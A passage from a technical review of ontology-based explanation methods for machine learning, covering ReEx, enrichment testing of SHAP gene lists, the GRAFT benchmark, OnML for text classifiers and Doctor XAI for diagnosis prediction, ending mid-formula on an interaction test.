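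In his master's thesis at the University of Ljubljana, *Razlage modelov strojnega učenja s posploševanjem predznanja* ("Explaining machine learning models using background knowledge generalization"), Stepišnik Perdih (2024) developed a similar method and asked domain experts to assess its explanations. The method extracts the most important features with established explainers, adds a clustering step, and generalizes with a new procedure. He tried it on an artificial domain and two public datasets. The experts found the generalizations sensible but too general for researchers, so he suggests offering them to other groups of users.

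Because the method had changed, this verdict does not apply directly to ReEx. But it fits the weakness of GenQ, which is that the kind of term these experts found least useful gets the highest scores. A measure based on experts' needs would have to penalize terms that are too broad as well as those that are too narrow.

Work on explanations for different audiences gives some support to the suggestion of other users. Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe a heart disease diagnosis with two explanations, one for a specialist and one for a lay person, and use the relations in a small ontology to move between the two levels of detail. A broad term may help a patient even if it adds nothing to what a cardiologist knows. ReEx has the ontology it would need for this, but no setting for the reader's level of knowledge. It generalizes terms until they reach the important genes of other classes, and the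 resulting terms may be far too general for a specialist or too specific for a patient to follow.

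## Testing whether important genes cluster in known processes

Unlike ReEx, an enrichment test calculates whether a process contains more of the genes with the highest SHAP values than expected by chance. Biologists have long used such tests on genes whose expression differs between two groups of samples, and the tests work equally well on a list of genes from an explainer. Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues claim that ReEx has an advantage over enrichment analysis, but they compared it only with direct mapping, so whether it performs better is unknown.

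### The hypergeometric test

The simplest version, over-representation analysis, needs four numbers: the $N$ genes in the background, the $K$ of them that belong to the process, the $n$ genes on the list, and the $k$ genes that are on the list and also in the process. If the list were a random draw from the background, it would contain $nK/N$ genes from the process on average, and the probability of at least $k$ hits would be

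$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{\min(n,K)}\frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Suppose 5 of a classifier's 50 top genes belong to a process that has 200 genes. Against a background of 20,000 genes, roughly the number of human protein-coding genes, a random list of 50 would contain 0.5 genes from that process on average. It would contain five or more about once in 7,000 draws.

Now suppose the classifier learned from the 1,213 genes of Breast A, and 100 of those belong to the process. The top 50 can only come from the 1,213, so a random list of 50 would contain 4.1 genes from the process on average.

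| Background | Genes in the process | Expected hits among 50 | Probability of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.00014 |
| 1,213 | 100 | 4.1 | 0.40 |

Both rows use the same classifier and the same top genes. The probability in the first row is tiny because the dataset was already rich in genes from this process before training. Against the smaller background, the list would need 13 hits to be as improbable as 5 hits are against the larger one. The right background for a classifier is therefore the set of features it received, after any filtering.

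With that background, the test can separate two cases that ReEx's acceptance rule treats alike. If 10 of 1,213 genes are important, a process with 200 genes would contain 1.6 of them by chance on average, so a single hit is no evidence of clustering. A process with 12 genes would contain 0.1 on average, and six hits would occur less than once in a billion random draws.

Researchers usually test thousands of terms at once. With 5,000 terms and a cutoff of 0.05, chance alone could produce up to 250 "significant" processes. To correct for this, researchers usually control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the terms reported as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ probabilities from lowest to highest, finds the last one that satisfies $p_{(i)}\le \frac{i}{m}q$, and accepts all terms up to that point, where $q$ is the tolerated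 share, often 0.05. The probability of 0.00014 would be too high by itself, because a single accepted term out of 5,000 needs a probability of at most 0.00001. It would pass if at least 14 terms, including this one, had probabilities that low.

*Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis* (Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora, 2024) found that several popular tools get the multiple-testing correction wrong because they count only the terms with at least one hit as tests. A short gene list hits few terms, so the tools correct for too few tests and let through too many false findings. The problem was markedly worse for lists of fewer than 500 genes, and lists of top SHAP genes are often much shorter than that.

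### Using the whole ranking

Over-representation analysis needs a cutoff, and the choice between the top 50 genes and the top 200 is mostly arbitrary. Rank-based methods avoid this choice by using every gene's score. The best known, gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA), goes down the ranked list keeping a running total that rises at each gene in the process and falls at every other gene. The enrichment score is the total's largest distance from zero. GSEA then shuffles the data many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a score at least as extreme.

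Sorting genes by signed SHAP values preserves the direction of each gene's effect, which ReEx loses by taking absolute values. *DeepDTF* (2026), whose model predicts whether cancer cells respond to a drug, runs GSEA on genes ranked this way. A positive enrichment score means that a pathway's genes tend to push the prediction towards sensitivity, and a negative score means that they tend to push it towards resistance. But in a linear model, a gene's SHAP values average exactly zero over the samples that define the base value, however important the gene is. A useful signed ranking therefore has to average over one class or some other subset of those samples.

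Ziemann and colleagues found evidence favouring rank-based methods and recommend them whenever genes have scores. In simulated data with known answers, the rank-based program fgsea was about as precise as the over-representation program fora and found 64% more of the true gene sets. They also analysed expression data from 37 lung cancer patients, then repeated the analysis with fewer patients. With five patients, fgsea recovered a median of 73% of the pathways it had found with all 37, against 42% for fora.

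But they scored genes by differential expression, and SHAP values may behave differently. A model built from decision trees may never use most of the genes, which then have SHAP values of zero or close to it. The order of those genes in the ranking is then arbitrary, and most of the information is in the top genes.

GSEA can estimate significance by shuffling either the sample labels or the genes. Shuffling labels preserves the correlations between genes, but for a SHAP ranking it would mean retraining and re-explaining the classifier each time. Studies such as *scHFBiMamba* (2026), which tests Gene Ontology processes for a heart disease classifier, instead shuffle the genes, using "preranked" GSEA with 1,000 permutations. Like the hypergeometric test, this treats genes as independent. But genes in the same process are often expressed together, and a classifier may spread its reliance over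 several of them, so five important genes from one process can provide little more evidence than one.

### What the background does to real results

The choice of background is the most common weakness in published enrichment analyses. Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, checked 186 articles from 2019. Only 8 of 197 over-representation analyses described an appropriate background. Of the 221 analyses with a statistical test, 119 described a correction for multiple testing. Wijesooriya and colleagues also reanalysed seven gene-expression datasets, once with the detected genes as the background and once with the whole genome. On average, only 44% of the terms found with either background were found with both.

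Using the wrong background gene set can make an enrichment test miss relevant processes as well as report false ones. *Transcriptomics for Clinical and Experimental Biology Research* compares four backgrounds for the same 729 genes and describes both false categories and missing key pathways in the results.

The clearest measurement for classifiers comes from *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, in which Bensmail (2025) trained 10,000 logistic regression models to tell tumours from normal tissue using the 1,000 genes whose expression varied most. Before training the models, Bensmail tested those 1,000 genes against the genome and found 184 enriched terms. The set included 110 genes from the immunoglobulin complex, part of the immune system, and a disproportionate number of keratinization genes. Any top-50 list from these models would therefore tend to show enrichment for such terms when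 tested against the genome, whatever the models had learned.

Bensmail then compared strongly and weakly regularised models, which differ in how heavily training penalises large coefficients. Their accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points, but they relied on different genes. For example, HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes of the strongly regularised models in 73 of 100 splits of the data, and never among those of the weakly regularised ones. For each split and each kind of model, Bensmail took the 50 genes with the largest average LIME attributions, which gave 200 lists. These lists produced many terms when tested against the whole genome, but only one list produced a significant term, and only one such term, when tested against the 1,000 genes the models had received.

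The null result could mean that the important genes do not cluster in processes, or that the test is too weak to show it. To find out, Bensmail planted groups of related genes in the lists. The test easily detected 30 immunoglobulin genes but missed 8 keratinization genes. The null result therefore rules out large clusters, but the test could still miss a classifier's reliance on a small process. Rajan and colleagues' finding of "keratinization" in head and neck tumours needs the same check, because their measured genes may have been rich in keratinization genes.

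In one analysis, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) tests for enriched terms against a suitable background, the panel of measured genes, and finds none that are significant. The analysis concerns dendritic cells, a type of immune cell, and covers the genes that only DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, placed in the top 100. The first term in the results has an odds ratio of 27.5, but this comes from a single gene, GLIPR1. Another gene, CD69, is the only hit for four of the other five terms. After correction, all six terms have a p-value of 0.14.

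Other studies do report significant processes. *A Machine Learning Pipeline for Multiple Sclerosis Biomarker Discovery* (2025) starts from 300 genes that SHAP marked as important, 167 of which also differed in expression between patients and controls. At a false discovery rate below 0.05, the list was enriched for sphingolipid signalling, the differentiation of several kinds of T cell, and Epstein-Barr virus infection, all of which have known links to the disease. This is encouraging, but immune pathways share many genes, so a classifier that relies on general immune genes could produce the Epstein-Barr result without detecting signs of the virus.

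### GRAFT: comparing explanations with expected biology

Almost any disease has links to many processes, so it is easy to find a plausible one after the fact. For the *GRAFT* benchmark, Serna-Aguilera, Jindal and colleagues (2026) fixed the expected terms in advance, which avoids this problem. They measured gene expression and physical traits in the same plants of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed used as a standard laboratory species. The models predict five traits: leaf area, the height of the flower stalk, the difference between leaf and air temperature, and two measures of photosynthesis called qL and FvP/FmP.

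The data cover 34,123 gene transcripts but only 23 usable plants, so in each round of cross-validation the researchers kept only the 1,024 genes whose expression correlated most strongly with any trait in the training plants. They trained three kinds of neural network. An ordinary network (MLP) has no information about how genes relate. A graph network (GCN) links genes with similar expression patterns, and a hypergraph network (HGNN) groups genes that share a Gene Ontology term.

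For each trait, they averaged each gene's absolute SHAP values over the test plants, combined the results across rounds, and took the top $k$ genes. They tested this set for enriched terms with the hypergeometric test. The score, called biological explanation recall or BER, is the fraction of expected terms that the test recovered:

$$\mathrm{BER@}k=\frac{|\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{enrich}}\cap\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{relevant}}|}{|\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{relevant}}|}$$

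The researchers chose the relevant terms by hand before running any model.

| Trait | MLP, top 500 | GCN, top 500 | HGNN, top 100 | HGNN, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf area | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| Flower stalk height | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.059 | 0.038 |
| qL | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.057 | 0.122 |
| FvP/FmP | 0.056 | 0.066 | 0.082 | 0.124 |
| Leaf temperature difference | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.100 | 0.072 |

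The hypergraph networks scored highest for every trait and list length, but even their best average, 0.124, means the test missed seven of every eight expected terms. The standard deviation between rounds was often larger than the average score. The best list length differed by trait, so a single cutoff would have favoured some traits over others.

Serna-Aguilera and colleagues conclude that a network's built-in structure determines whether its explanations make biological sense. The comparison is partly circular, because a hypergraph network passes information between genes that share a Gene Ontology term. This tends to spread importance across those genes, and the BER score rises when important genes form such groups. The researchers also ran a check that doesn't use the Gene Ontology, comparing the top 1,024 genes with those whose expression differed between the four genetic lines of plants.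 For one hypergraph design, HConv, the two sets overlapped far more than expected by chance, with p-values from about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-28}$. HyperGCN received the same gene groups but showed no more overlap than chance, with p-values above 0.7, so the groups alone don't explain HConv's result.

The networks may also have learned little that an explanation could reveal. Their typical prediction errors are close to 1 for all five traits, even though leaf area is measured in pixels and temperature in degrees, so the researchers probably rescaled each trait to a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, always guessing the average would also give an error of about 1. Low BER scores may therefore reflect poor models at least as much as poor explanations. Because BER measures agreement with expected biology, a model that predicts well from an unexpected process would also score badly, even if SHAP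 explained the model perfectly.

### Genes with many annotations and genes with none

Serna-Aguilera and colleagues note that gaps in the Gene Ontology limit BER. These gaps are uneven across genes. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all genes have equally many annotations and approaches 1 when a few genes have nearly all of them. The coefficient for human genes in the Gene Ontology rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017, while the number of annotations grew from 32,259 to 185,276. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, also accounted for how specific the annotations are and found that inequality remained high from 2013 to 2022.

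At the extremes, according to *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era*, the gene for transforming growth factor beta 1 has more than 1,000 terms, C6orf62 has two, and 611 protein-coding genes have none. If the growth factor gene is on a classifier's list, it adds a hit to each of its terms. The hypergeometric test accounts for the size of each term, but it assumes that every background gene is equally likely to be on the list. If well-studied genes are listed more often for an unrelated reason, such as being easier to measure, terms full of well-studied genes will look enriched.

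Genes without annotations cannot count towards the enrichment of any term. In *AGP* (2025), an earlier study of Arabidopsis traits, SHAP's top gene for a random forest was AT2G01100, about which little is known except that it encodes proteins. Haynes and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers follow up the genes that enrichment analysis can interpret, those genes gain more annotations, and the unannotated ones drop out again next time. An explainer could help to break this cycle because it ranks genes regardless of how well studied they are, but only if researchers publish the gene list along with the terms.

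Unannotated genes should also stay in the background, since the classifier could have relied on them. Some tools remove them, which makes the background too small and enrichment look weaker than it is. When Ziemann and colleagues put them back for one dataset, the number of significant Gene Ontology terms rose from 8 to 54. Ziemann and colleagues also advise caution with any term based on three or fewer genes, which includes all six terms in the dendritic cell analysis.

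*On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* describes two ways to handle genes with very many annotations. Researchers can repeat the test without the most heavily annotated genes and keep only the terms that remain significant, or they can give those genes less weight. Both methods can discard real findings. *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis* reports that the number of Gene Ontology terms a gene has is enough to predict its links to genetic diseases. This may partly be because researchers tend to study familiar genes, but some genes probably do take part in many processes and many diseases, so a classifier's use of them may be justified.

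## OnML and Doctor XAI: using an ontology to choose which inputs to perturb

ReEx and enrichment tests start from attributions that an explainer has already computed, so the ontology cannot affect them. OnML and Doctor XAI use an ontology earlier, to decide which parts of an input to remove together before querying the classifier. OnML explains text classifiers, and Doctor XAI explains a neural network that predicts diagnoses from hospital records. Like LIME, both train a local surrogate on altered inputs.

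### Which words form a tuple

Lai, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *Ontology-based Interpretable Machine Learning for Textual Data*, designed OnML because LIME explains a text with a list of separate words. If the list contains "smoking" and "weed", readers have to guess whether the two words mattered together. OnML looks for pairs of words that domain knowledge connects. Two words $x_k$ and $x_l$ form an "ontology-based tuple" $(x_k, x_l)$ if they meet three conditions:

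1. The ontology has concepts $A$ and $B$ such that $x_k$ belongs to $A$ and $x_l$ belongs to $B$.
2. The ontology has a direct link from $A$ to $B$.
3. The words stand in the same sentence, no further apart than a threshold $\gamma$.

Lai and colleagues illustrate this with an ontology of drug abuse and a text of two sentences: "She uses orange juice and does not like weed ..." The threshold is 3.

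| Pair | Concepts | Direct link | Close enough | Tuple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (smoke, addiction) | Abuse Behavior, Side Effect | yes | yes | yes |
| (smoke, headache) | Abuse Behavior, Symptom | yes | yes | yes |
| (addiction, headache) | Side Effect, Symptom | no | yes | no |
| (weed, smoke) | Drug, Abuse Behavior | yes | no, different sentences | no |
| (weed, use) | Drug, Abuse Behavior | yes | no, too far apart | no |

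The ontology links drugs to abuse behaviours, so only the distance condition excludes (weed, smoke) and (weed, use). In this text the condition gives the right result, because the woman uses juice and dislikes weed. But word distance is a crude substitute for grammatical analysis. "He uses weed killer" and "She does not use weed" would both meet all three conditions, though neither says that anyone uses weed.

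### Removing two words as one

LIME keeps or drops each word separately, but OnML makes one random draw for both words of a tuple, so every altered copy of the text contains both or neither. OnML treats all other words as LIME does, then fits the same kind of weighted linear model.

A small calculation shows what this gains and loses. Suppose a classifier gives a tweet a probability of 0.9 for drug abuse when a certain condition holds and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose also that each draw keeps a word, or a tuple, half the time, and that all copies count equally. The linear model then gets these coefficients:

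| The classifier gives 0.9 if the tweet contains | "smoking", drawn separately | "weed", drawn separately | Both words, drawn as a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| both words | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| at least one of them | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "weed", with or without "smoking" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the classifier needs both words, drawing them separately gives a poor linear model, which predicts 0.7 for the full tweet where the classifier gives 0.9. Drawing them as a pair gives the correct total effect of 0.8, but it also gives 0.8 for the other two classifiers, including the one that ignores "smoking". When two words always appear and disappear together, the copies determine only the sum of their coefficients. OnML can therefore present "smoking weed" as the reason for a prediction that depends on "weed" alone, a mistake ordinary LIME would not make.

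Copies that contain just one of the two words distinguish the classifier that ignores "smoking" from the others, and LIME makes many of them. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020), LIME's standard software first picks how many distinct words to delete, with every number equally likely, then picks the words at random. By the paper's formulas, about 36% of the copies of a tweet with twelve different words contain exactly one of any two given words. OnML makes no such copies when the two words form a tuple.

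Tuples can also overlap. "Smoke" belongs to two tuples in the example, but Lai and colleagues give their sampling formula for only one. If both tuples have to stay whole, "smoke", "addiction" and "headache" must all be kept or removed together, and we can then learn even less about each word from the copies.

### Assembling an explanation

OnML ranks candidate phrases by an importance score. For a phrase $r$ in a text $x$, the score is

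$$IC(r)=\bar c_r\,\bigl(f(x)-f(x/r)\bigr)$$

where $\bar c_r$ is the average coefficient of the phrase's words in the linear model, and $f(x/r)$ is the classifier's output after deleting the phrase. This combines the surrogate's estimate with a direct test on the classifier, which is a good idea, but multiplying the two creates a problem with signs. A phrase with an average coefficient of 0.2 whose deletion lowers the output by 0.3 scores 0.06. A phrase that counts against the prediction, with a coefficient of −0.2 and a deletion that raises the output by 0.3, also scores 0.06.

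For long texts, OnML adds what Lai and colleagues call learnable anchors. The user supplies seed words, which in their experiment were "not", "no", "illegal", "against" and "without". When a sentence contains a seed, OnML extends it to the right one word at a time, scores each version, and keeps the best. Starting from "not", it might compare "not sending", "not sending information" and "not sending information to". These anchors differ from those in the better-known explainer Anchors, which searches for a small set of words that almost guarantees the classifier's prediction.

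OnML also uses OLLIE, an existing program that extracts subject, predicate and object from sentences. A set of rules then combines the pieces:

- Two tuples that share a word merge if their other words belong to the same concept, or if one tuple ends with the word that begins the other.
- A connecting word such as "because" or "therefore" joins the explanation if it stands between words of the tuples.
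- Tuples, anchors and OLLIE's extractions are put together in the order of the original sentence.
- If a text has no tuples, the explanation consists of anchors only.

In one mortgage complaint, the tuple was (loss, application), the anchor was "not sending information", and OLLIE extracted "a letter; denied; mitigation application". The final explanation was "a letter in saying loss mitigation application denied for not sending information". This is easy to follow, but it copies 12 of the original sentence's 17 words, and the ontology supplied two of those 12.

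The rules allow only words from the text, so the ontology affects which words OnML groups but never adds a more general description. To find the tuple, OnML has to establish that a tweet combines a drug with an abuse behaviour, but it doesn't report this. Printing the two concept names beside the phrase would be an easy improvement. ReEx has roughly the opposite limitation, since it produces general terms but doesn't check them against the classifier.

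### Drug tweets and mortgage complaints

Lai and colleagues tested OnML on two datasets and built an ontology for each. They clustered words from each dataset into concepts, and people then removed unsuitable ones. The ontologies should therefore cover these texts better than a ready-made ontology would.

| | Tweets | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 9,700 | 13,965 |
| Average length in words | 12 | 285 |
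| Classes | 2 | 16 |
| Classifier | linear support vector machine | LSTM, a recurrent neural network |
| Accuracy | 83.6% | 53% |
| Ontology | 506 terms, 18 relations | 572 terms, 9 relations |
| Distance threshold | 3 | 10 |

The baselines were LIME and OLLIE. For the complaints, the researchers also added the learned anchors to OLLIE's results and tested a version of OnML without OLLIE, called "Ontology". They didn't use anchors for the tweets because tweets are so short.

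The OnML paper measures how much an explanation mattered by deleting its words and classifying the text again. For 300 tweets about drug abuse, it deletes the top explanation from OnML or OLLIE. For LIME, it deletes the same number of words as OnML's explanation contained, choosing those with the highest weights.

| | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Change in score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OnML | 25.52 | 33.48 |
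| OLLIE | 15.47 | 23.52 |
| LIME | 15.04 | 26.98 |

The fall in accuracy is a better measure than the change in score. The change in score is calculated by averaging the importance scores of the deleted explanations, and OnML selects its explanations by that same score. For LIME, importance is the word's weight in the linear model, so the change in score does not measure the same thing for both methods.

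Deleting OnML's phrases lowers accuracy much more than deleting LIME's words, which is puzzling because a linear support vector machine adds up a contribution from each word and so has few joint effects for OnML to discover. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that for a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a word is close to the model's own weight multiplied by the word's value in the text. LIME's top words should therefore be nearly the most damaging ones to delete, and a phrase of the same length should not do much better. The experiment may have ranked LIME's words by absolute weight, so that some of the deleted words counted against the prediction. Whatever the reason, the result is weak evidence for the value of grouping words. A better test would compare OnML with a version that pairs neighbouring words at random.

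On the complaints, deleting the top one, two or three explanations changed the score most for OnML. The researchers also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose the best explanation, with four workers for each of 300 tweets and five for each of 300 complaints. The workers saw the text, its label and the prediction, along with the explanations in random order and without the methods' names. OnML did best on both datasets, and on the complaints the Ontology version also beat LIME and OLLIE.

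The examples make the workers' preference easy to understand. For one tweet, OnML produced "i smoking weed", while OLLIE's output included "chinese food; be eating on; a roof". For a complaint about refinancing a loan, the Ontology version gave only "fha loan", whereas OnML's phrase included the claim that the FHA, a US government mortgage insurer, does not review loans. But the workers could not see how the classifier had reached its prediction, so they could judge only how convincing a reason each phrase gave for the label. A phrase can be convincing even if the classifier did not use it. Knab and colleagues find that user studies of LIME variants follow no standard procedure, and that many variants are compared only with the original LIME. OnML's comparison with OLLIE and a reduced version of itself is better than that, but it lacks a baseline that samples words in groups chosen without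 an ontology.

### Finding similar patients

Medical records often come with the knowledge needed to group their inputs. *Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) explains the predictions of Doctor AI, a recurrent neural network that predicts the diagnoses of a patient's next hospital visit from earlier visits. Each visit is a list of codes from ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which is a tree of "is a" relations. For example, code 276.2 (acidosis) belongs to category 276 (disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance), which belongs to broader blocks of metabolic diseases.

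Doctor XAI finds the $k$ real patients most similar to the one whose prediction needs explaining and alters their records, whereas LIME would alter that patient's own record. Altered copies of a single record might all receive the same prediction, and a surrogate can't learn anything from examples that all have the same label.

To find similar patients, Doctor XAI first compares codes with the Wu–Palmer similarity:

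$$\mathrm{WuP}(c_1,c_2)=\frac{2\,d(L,R)}{d(c_1,L)+d(c_2,L)+2\,d(L,R)}$$

Here $L$ is the lowest common ancestor of the two codes, $R$ is the root, and $d$ counts the steps between two points in the tree. The lowest common ancestor of codes 276.1 and 276.2 is 276, which is three steps below the root, so their similarity is $6/(1+1+6)=0.75$. For codes from different categories of the block 270–279, the lowest common ancestor is one level higher, and the similarity is 0.5. Code 530.1, a disease of the oesophagus, shares only the root with 276.1, so their similarity is 0.

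The distance between two visits is the smallest total weight of the edits that turn one list of codes into the other. Replacing a code has a weight of 1 minus the similarity between the two codes, and adding or deleting a code has a weight of 1. Replacing 276.1 with 276.2 therefore has a weight of only 0.25. Dynamic time warping then compares whole histories by finding the alignment of their visits with the smallest total distance, allowing one visit to match several.

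The distance between visits is a weighted Levenshtein distance, so it depends on the order of codes within a visit, even though that order carries no meaning. For example, a visit with 276.1 followed by 530.1 is at distance 2 from a visit with the same codes in reverse. Sorting the codes first would prevent this.

### Masking a whole category of diagnoses

Doctor XAI then makes altered copies of the similar patients. It picks one code at random from a patient's history and removes every code in the same category. In Panigutti and colleagues' example, it picks 276.4:

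| Visit | Original codes | After masking category 276 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276.1, 276.2 | none |
| 2 | 276.4, 530.1 | 530.1 |
| 3 | 507, 530 | 507, 530 |
| 4 | 276.2, 530.19 | 530.19 |

The patient has seven different codes, which allow $2^7=128$ combinations of present and absent codes. The three categories 276, 507 and 530 allow only eight. Masking by category also removes information more thoroughly. If only 276.4 were masked, the network could still detect a fluid or acid-base disorder from 276.1 and 276.2, so its prediction might not change and the condition would look unimportant.

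The network predicts diagnoses for all the altered histories, and Doctor XAI trains a decision tree to imitate these predictions. An ordinary tree needs a fixed set of columns instead of a sequence of visits, so Doctor XAI turns each code into a number. It adds 1/2 if the code occurs in the last visit, 1/4 if it occurs in the visit before that, then 1/8, and so on. In the original history above, 276.2 occurs in the first and last of four visits, so its value is $1/16+1/2=0.5625$. The explanation is the list of conditions on the patient's path through the tree.

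For comparison, Panigutti and colleagues used a "normal perturbation" that needs no ontology. It converts the similar patients' histories to numbers, draws new values for each code from a normal distribution with that code's mean and standard deviation, and converts the results back into visits. Like Kernel SHAP, it ignores correlations between features, so some of the altered histories may be unrealistic.

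### How well the trees imitate the network

The researchers trained Doctor AI on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients in Boston. They excluded patients with only one visit, which left 7,499 patients, with 4,880 different codes and about 13 codes per visit. The network predicted 272 broader groups of diagnoses, and the explanations concerned its top ten predictions. Those ten contained 35.0% of the actual diagnoses on average, compared with 38.3% for predicting the patient's most frequent earlier diagnoses. Fidelity can still be tested on a weak network, but these explanations describe predictions that a doctor would have little reason to use.

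The researchers compared three procedures on 1,000 patients. The first used the ontology both to find similar patients and to alter them, and the second used it only to find them. The third did not use the ontology and measured similarity by the share of codes that visits have in common (Jaccard similarity). Fidelity is an F1 score, which is high only if the tree predicts most of the network's diagnoses and few others. In each cell below, the left value is for a tree trained on the real similar patients, and the right value is for one trained on altered copies.

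| Similar patients found with | Alteration | $k=10$ | $k=30$ | $k=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ontology | by category | 0.81 / 0.89 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.12 / 0.79 |
| ontology | normal | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.10 / 0.76 |
| Jaccard similarity | normal | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.47 | 0.68 / 0.78 |

With ten similar patients ($k=10$), using the ontology throughout gives a fidelity of 0.89, against 0.77 without it. With fifty, the advantage almost disappears (0.79 against 0.78). With the normal perturbation, the ontology-based distance alone gives lower fidelity than Jaccard similarity at $k=10$ and $k=50$, and higher fidelity only at $k=30$. Panigutti and colleagues do not explain why two values at $k=50$ fall to 0.12 and 0.10.

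The advantage of masking by category is also smaller than it looks, because each procedure tests its trees on its own altered patients. In the two rows that use the ontology to find similar patients, the trees trained on real patients have the same training data, yet at $k=10$ they score 0.81 on patients altered by category and 0.70 on patients altered by the normal perturbation. That 0.11 gap must come almost entirely from the test patients. The gap for trees trained on altered copies is 0.16, so much of it may be due to an easier test. Masking only removes codes from real histories, which probably makes the network's predictions easier to imitate than they are for histories made of random values.

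A fairer comparison would test all trees on the same patients. It would also include a procedure that masks random groups of codes of the same size, because masking by category differs from the normal perturbation in other ways besides its use of ICD-9.

The researchers also report a "hit" score for agreement on the patient being explained, with averages between 0.93 and 1.00. The score is 1 minus the Hamming distance, which is usually the share of labels on which two predictions differ, so a tree can score high even when its predictions are poor. With 272 labels and ten predictions, a tree that predicted no diagnoses would score 0.96, and a tree that predicted ten wrong diagnoses would score 0.93. The two procedures with fidelities of 0.12 and 0.10 both have a hit score of 0.93.

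Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues got steadier results in a 2023 follow-up, *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support*. They retrained Doctor AI on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database. They selected 43,697 patients with at least two admissions, used 29,714 of them for training, and explained the network's predictions for 1,000 test patients with common heart conditions. At $k=10$, fidelity was 0.90 with the ontology and 0.80 without it. At $k=30$, it was 0.86 and 0.77. The advantage therefore persists with more data, but they measured fidelity in the same way as before, so the results don't show how much of the advantage comes from the way it is measured.

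### Rules about single codes

The explanations use individual diagnosis codes rather than the categories that guided the masking. In the original paper's example, one condition is that code 584.5, a type of acute kidney failure, has a value above 0.12. A diagnosis in the third-to-last visit counts as 0.125, so the condition means the patient had this diagnosis at least once in the last three visits.

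This is more specific than the evidence supports. If a similar patient has several codes in category 584, masking always removes them together, so the masked copies can't show which of those codes mattered to the network. Differences between the similar patients provide some information about single codes, but masking tests the category as a whole. Doctor XAI could instead give each category its own column in the tree. A rule about kidney failure in general would match the test better and would probably be easier to read.

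The 2023 study turned the rules into sentences. For a patient the network predicted would have a heart attack, the rule required a value above 0.3125 for V45.82 (an earlier angioplasty), a value above 0.375 for 414.01 (narrowed coronary arteries), and a value of at most 0.34375 for 357.2 (nerve damage from diabetes). The resulting sentence was that doctors recorded the angioplasty and the narrowed arteries at least once in the last two visits, but did not record the nerve damage in the last visit. To produce this sentence, the program rounds the thresholds to multiples of 0.25, which loosens the conditions. For example, a patient whose angioplasty appears only in the second-to-last visit has a value of 0.25, and so fits the sentence but not the rule.

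The researchers also tested an interface with these sentences on 41 healthcare providers, mostly nurses and doctors. Each participant estimated a patient's risk of a heart attack, saw the network's prediction, and could then revise the estimate. The median participant moved 33% of the way towards the prediction with an explanation, compared with 12% without one. Participants' stated trust did not change significantly. Every prediction in the study was correct, so the study did not test whether explanations help people recognise the network's mistakes.

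Several participants found the ICD-9 codes confusing, and one complained that the interface only highlighted high-risk codes and did not explain anything. Panigutti and colleagues responded by showing the sentences first and hiding the codes until a user asks for more detail. The sentences still name individual diagnoses, although they could have used broader categories from the ICD-9 tree.

### Pairs that the ontology does not link

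A classifier can learn any combination of features that helps it fit its training data, whether or not an ontology connects them. If OnML's ontology doesn't link two words, OnML samples them separately, as LIME does. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) describes an artificial classifier that calls a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad", or if it contains "good". When all three words are present, LIME gives "not" and "bad" the same positive weight and "good" a higher one. LIME's explanation includes all the relevant words but doesn't show that "not" and "bad" work only as a pair.

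OnML may even leave such words out of its explanation. It builds explanations from tuples, anchors and OLLIE's extractions, so a word with a high coefficient appears only if it belongs to one of them. This matters most when a classifier relies on something irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues detected the fault in their "atheism" classifier because LIME could list "Posting" and "Host". An ontology of religion is unlikely to contain those words, and an explanation built around its tuples could easily omit them.

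Doctor XAI has a similar problem with related diagnoses in different branches of ICD-9. Diabetes is category 250, among the metabolic diseases, but nerve damage from diabetes is code 357.2, among the diseases of the nervous system. Their Wu–Palmer similarity is 0. If Doctor XAI masks category 250 but the patient also has code 357.2, the record still shows that the patient has diabetes, and the network may make the same prediction as before. Diabetes would then seem unimportant, although the network relies on it. Masking by category prevents this error only when the related codes are in the same category.

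Doctor XAI has an advantage over OnML when a prediction requires two diagnoses together. Removing either diagnosis changes the prediction, and Doctor XAI's tree can represent the combination by putting both conditions on one path, whereas OnML's linear model can only add up separate effects.

One can also test for a joint effect directly, without an ontology. For two words $a$ and $b$, this takes the classifier's output for the full text, for the text without each word, and for the text without both:

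$$I(a,b)=f(\text{both})-f(\text{only }a)-f(\text{only }b)+f(\text{neither})$$

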